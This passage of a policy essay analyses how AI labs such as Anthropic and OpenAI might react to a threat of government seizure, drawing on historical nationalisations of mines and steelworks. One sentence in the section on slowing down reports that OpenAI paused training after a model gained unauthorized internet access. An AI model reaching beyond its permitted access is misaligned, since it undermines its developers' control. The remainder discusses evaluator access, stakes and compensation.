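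The sequence in which employees leave may reveal more about why they are leaving than the number who leave. In jhallard's hypothetical case, senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as their developers intend, leave first because an order to remove a model's refusals offends their convictions. People who joined for the money leave later, after the company's shares have lost value. A competitor's offer of higher pay probably wouldn't produce the same sequence.

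Where people go also matters, because an engineer who moves from one American lab to another would still be subject to a plan to merge them all. Moves to universities, foreign companies or new firms too small to interest the government would fit the prediction better.

There are good reasons to doubt that researchers would leave. Some may think a national project is the safest way to build powerful AI, and many would stay to use the best computers. The evidence from Yandex is also ambiguous, because a war had just begun and the company's engineers had many reasons to leave Russia.

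### What labs disclose

AI labs became more open in some ways in 2026, contrary to what the oil studies would predict for firms under threat. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. A company trying to look less valuable to the government would not volunteer that information.

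OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict the next word of a text. The figures are commercially sensitive, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. However, they come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

Other evidence points towards more secrecy. Both companies had promised outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, but the blogger thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators are not getting all of it, because the labs have intellectual property to protect. He also points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping another as its own policy. This shows how a lab could meet a reporting rule without revealing much, though having two documents doesn't mean that either hides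 anything.

Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, which makes the weights harder to steal, and says it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). A lab would want this protection against foreign spies and competitors even if it fully trusted its own government.

A lab that fears seizure will resist government testers in particular, perhaps while still welcoming private ones, whereas a lab worried about rivals will publish less but still let government testers in. Anthropic has asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or the organizations they license, so worry about rivals fits its behavior much better than fear of seizure. Selling shares to the public also limits how much a lab can hide, because investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus.

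### Allies, and a share for the government

Labs will almost certainly give outsiders a stake in their independence, because they already do so to raise money. Anthropic's suppliers own part of it and expect huge payments from it. Its memoranda with Britain and Singapore give those governments a smaller interest in keeping their access to it. A clause letting lenders demand their money back if the state took control would be clearer evidence that a lab was defending itself against seizure, though private lenders often want such clauses to protect them in an ordinary takeover.

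Kennecott's experience suggests that such allies protect a debt better than ownership. Labs face an added danger, because a supplier that would lose heavily if a lab failed might itself ask for the kind of government rescue jhallard describes.

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested giving the US government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at the March valuation of $852 billion. Under his proposal, other leading American developers would also give up 5% stakes, and a government fund would hold them all. According to Avcioglu, it was unclear whether the other companies would agree. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes the talks as early and taking place amid rising political pressure.

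The offer resembles Kennecott's sale of 51% of El Teniente, but a 5% stake would do little to reduce the government's gain from a seizure. Suppose a lab is worth 100 in private hands and 70 under the state, because some staff would leave. A government with no shares gains 70 by seizing it without compensation. If it already owns 5%, it loses shares worth 5, for a net gain of 65. With 51%, the net gain would be only 19. A 5% stake would have to protect the lab politically, for example by making officials reluctant to damage a company whose profits they had promised to the public.

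The timing also weakens the idea that OpenAI offered the government a stake to protect itself from seizure. According to a CNBC report that Avcioglu cites, Altman first pitched a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, more than a year before the conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon. He said a public stake was the best way to share the gains from AI, and he may have meant it. He may also have hoped for government money and goodwill, which a company spending so much on computing would value whether or not it feared seizure.

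Giving the government shares is a risky way to seek protection. President Trump later said he should have asked for a larger stake in Intel, as Vernon would have expected. A fund that already held shares in every major lab would also make the labs easier to merge.

### Faster use of existing models

An AI lab can do something similar to high-grading by moving computing time from research, which leads to better models later, to serving customers, which brings in money now. The parallel isn't exact, because running a model doesn't wear it out. Suppose a unit of computing earns 2 this year if it serves customers, or 3 next year if it goes into research. Ignoring interest, the lab should serve customers if it thinks the chance of losing the business before next year is more than a third. A seizure would then give the state a lab with good recent revenue but a weaker successor model than it would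 otherwise have had.

Anthropic uses most of its computing for research and training, so it could redirect plenty of it to serving customers. A rise in that share would be the best sign that the lab feared a seizure, provided its rivals didn't show the same rise. Growing demand could also increase the share of computing used for customers.

A threatened lab might instead hurry to finish its next model, as some American landowners built sooner when they expected limits on development. A stronger model might improve the lab's bargaining position or bring in money before the state seized the lab. Hurrying would leave less time for safety tests, and outsiders might notice shorter gaps between training a model and using it.

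In late 2026 the two leading labs said they were slowing down. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after one got unauthorized access to the internet.

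From outside, Anthropic's delay looks a little like running down an asset, because it postponed an investment while its products kept selling. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that new versions of Fable and Mythos came out on 9 November. It also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one. Amodei says the company delayed because it wanted a higher standard of safety, and that no security incident prompted the decision.

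His account is a more convincing explanation than fear of seizure. Anthropic said it had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security and safety work, with more than a hundred to follow, and it was still signing computing contracts. It had told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. The decision therefore came before Democratic victories in the November elections made new AI laws more likely.

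### Releasing the weights

If a lab published its model weights, the state would still have a working model, whereas a ruined mine produces nothing until somebody repairs it. A government that wanted the model for its own offices would lose almost nothing, but one that wanted to be the only one with it, or to sell access, would lose most of what it hoped to gain. It also couldn't get the copies back, while money and time can usually repair a mine.

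Publishing its model weights would reduce the value of only one generation of a lab's models, and the state could still take its staff, chips and unpublished research. It would also hurt shareholders, help competitors and make misuse harder to prevent. No owner in the ten cases gave its property to everyone to keep it from a government. Some labs publish weights as an ordinary business strategy, so only a sudden release by a lab that had always kept its best models closed would suggest a response to the threat of seizure.

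### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei asked Congress to give the government more power over his company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws on risk assessments, testing and auditing, external evaluators inside the labs, and limits on the speed of development. Under these laws, the government could temporarily halt work on a model that had become too powerful to contain easily. Labs would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

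Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement hours later. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Only Amodei asked for binding law, though some coverage treated the two statements as a joint appeal for regulation. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's thresholds depend on an agreement among labs, with no specific role for governments and no way to deal with a lab that ignores them.

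A company that expected a seizure might want a law like Amodei's. In 2026 Anthropic had faced a designation, a presidential ban and an export directive, all at short notice. Published thresholds would make the government's next move easier to predict, and officials who could lawfully stop a dangerous model would have less reason to take over the company that made it. But officials could also use a power to halt training for creeping expropriation. If they halted a lab's training for six months, the lab would still have to pay for computing while its models became outdated. The law would protect owners only if it also limited when officials could use that power.

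There are simpler explanations. Amodei has warned about these dangers for years and may believe what he writes. A law would also bind his competitors, and OpenAI argues that without common standards a careful lab loses ground to a faster one. Federal rules can also save companies money. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that today's AI should not have to face a "50-state patchwork" of laws. That motive doesn't fit Amodei very well, because in passages thezvi quotes, he says that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect companies from being sued.

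Some lab leaders may want the state more involved. Altman suggested a public stake early on, and Amodei proposed a government power to halt development, although a small shareholding and regulation are both much less than nationalization. Leaders who welcomed consolidation would have no reason to move assets abroad or hide information. The company would then cooperate, while resistance would come from shareholders or staff. Its signs would be investor lawsuits and departures from research teams.

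### Notice, compensation and cut-off dates

Long notice of a seizure would make nearly every prediction in the table more likely to come true, and it would do more damage at a lab than at a steelworks. Suppose a lab's best model loses half its value every six months, and its owners stop training a successor as soon as a nationalization law passes. If they had ten months' notice, as British steel owners did in 1949, the state would inherit a model worth about a third of what it was worth when the law passed. A sudden takeover would prevent that loss and leave no time to set up foreign subsidiaries. But it wouldn't prevent resignations, and the shock might cause more of them.

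Compensation would reduce the owners' reasons to strip the company's assets, but a fixed sum would give them no reason to train the next model. The government could give them one by refunding what they spent on training during the notice period.

Anthropic's shares now have a market price that could be used to value the company, but the result would depend on the date chosen. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November alone, so using that day's closing price instead of the previous one would have raised the compensation by almost a sixth. An average over several months before anyone proposed a takeover would be fairer and less likely to reflect investors' fear of seizure, which probably held down El Águila's price in Mexico.

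Paying shareholders quickly might even speed up departures, because many researchers own shares and would suddenly have cash and no stake in the lab's future. If the government wanted them to stay, it would need to spread some of the money over several years and pay it only to people who remained. That could keep researchers who care about money, but it would do little to keep those who objected to the takeover itself.

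Cut-off dates like those in the British acts would discourage late transfers of patents, subsidiaries and cash, but they would not stop engineers from leaving with what they know. If the date were announced in advance, labs would hurry to sign foreign deals before it. Britain avoided this in 1949 by backdating its rule on payments. With a date set much further back, though, a foreign data centre that a lab began for good commercial reasons might later look like an attempt to escape seizure. Lenders would then be wary of financing any overseas site, so the law would need to exempt ordinary business.

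Governments could also discourage early defensive moves by limiting what they can demand later, as the Safe Harbor program may have done among landowners in North Carolina. A similar law for AI labs might forbid officials to use what safety evaluators learn to justify taking over a company. Labs would have less reason to restrict evaluators' access if they believed the promise. After the events of 2026, Anthropic would probably want the promise to come from Congress.
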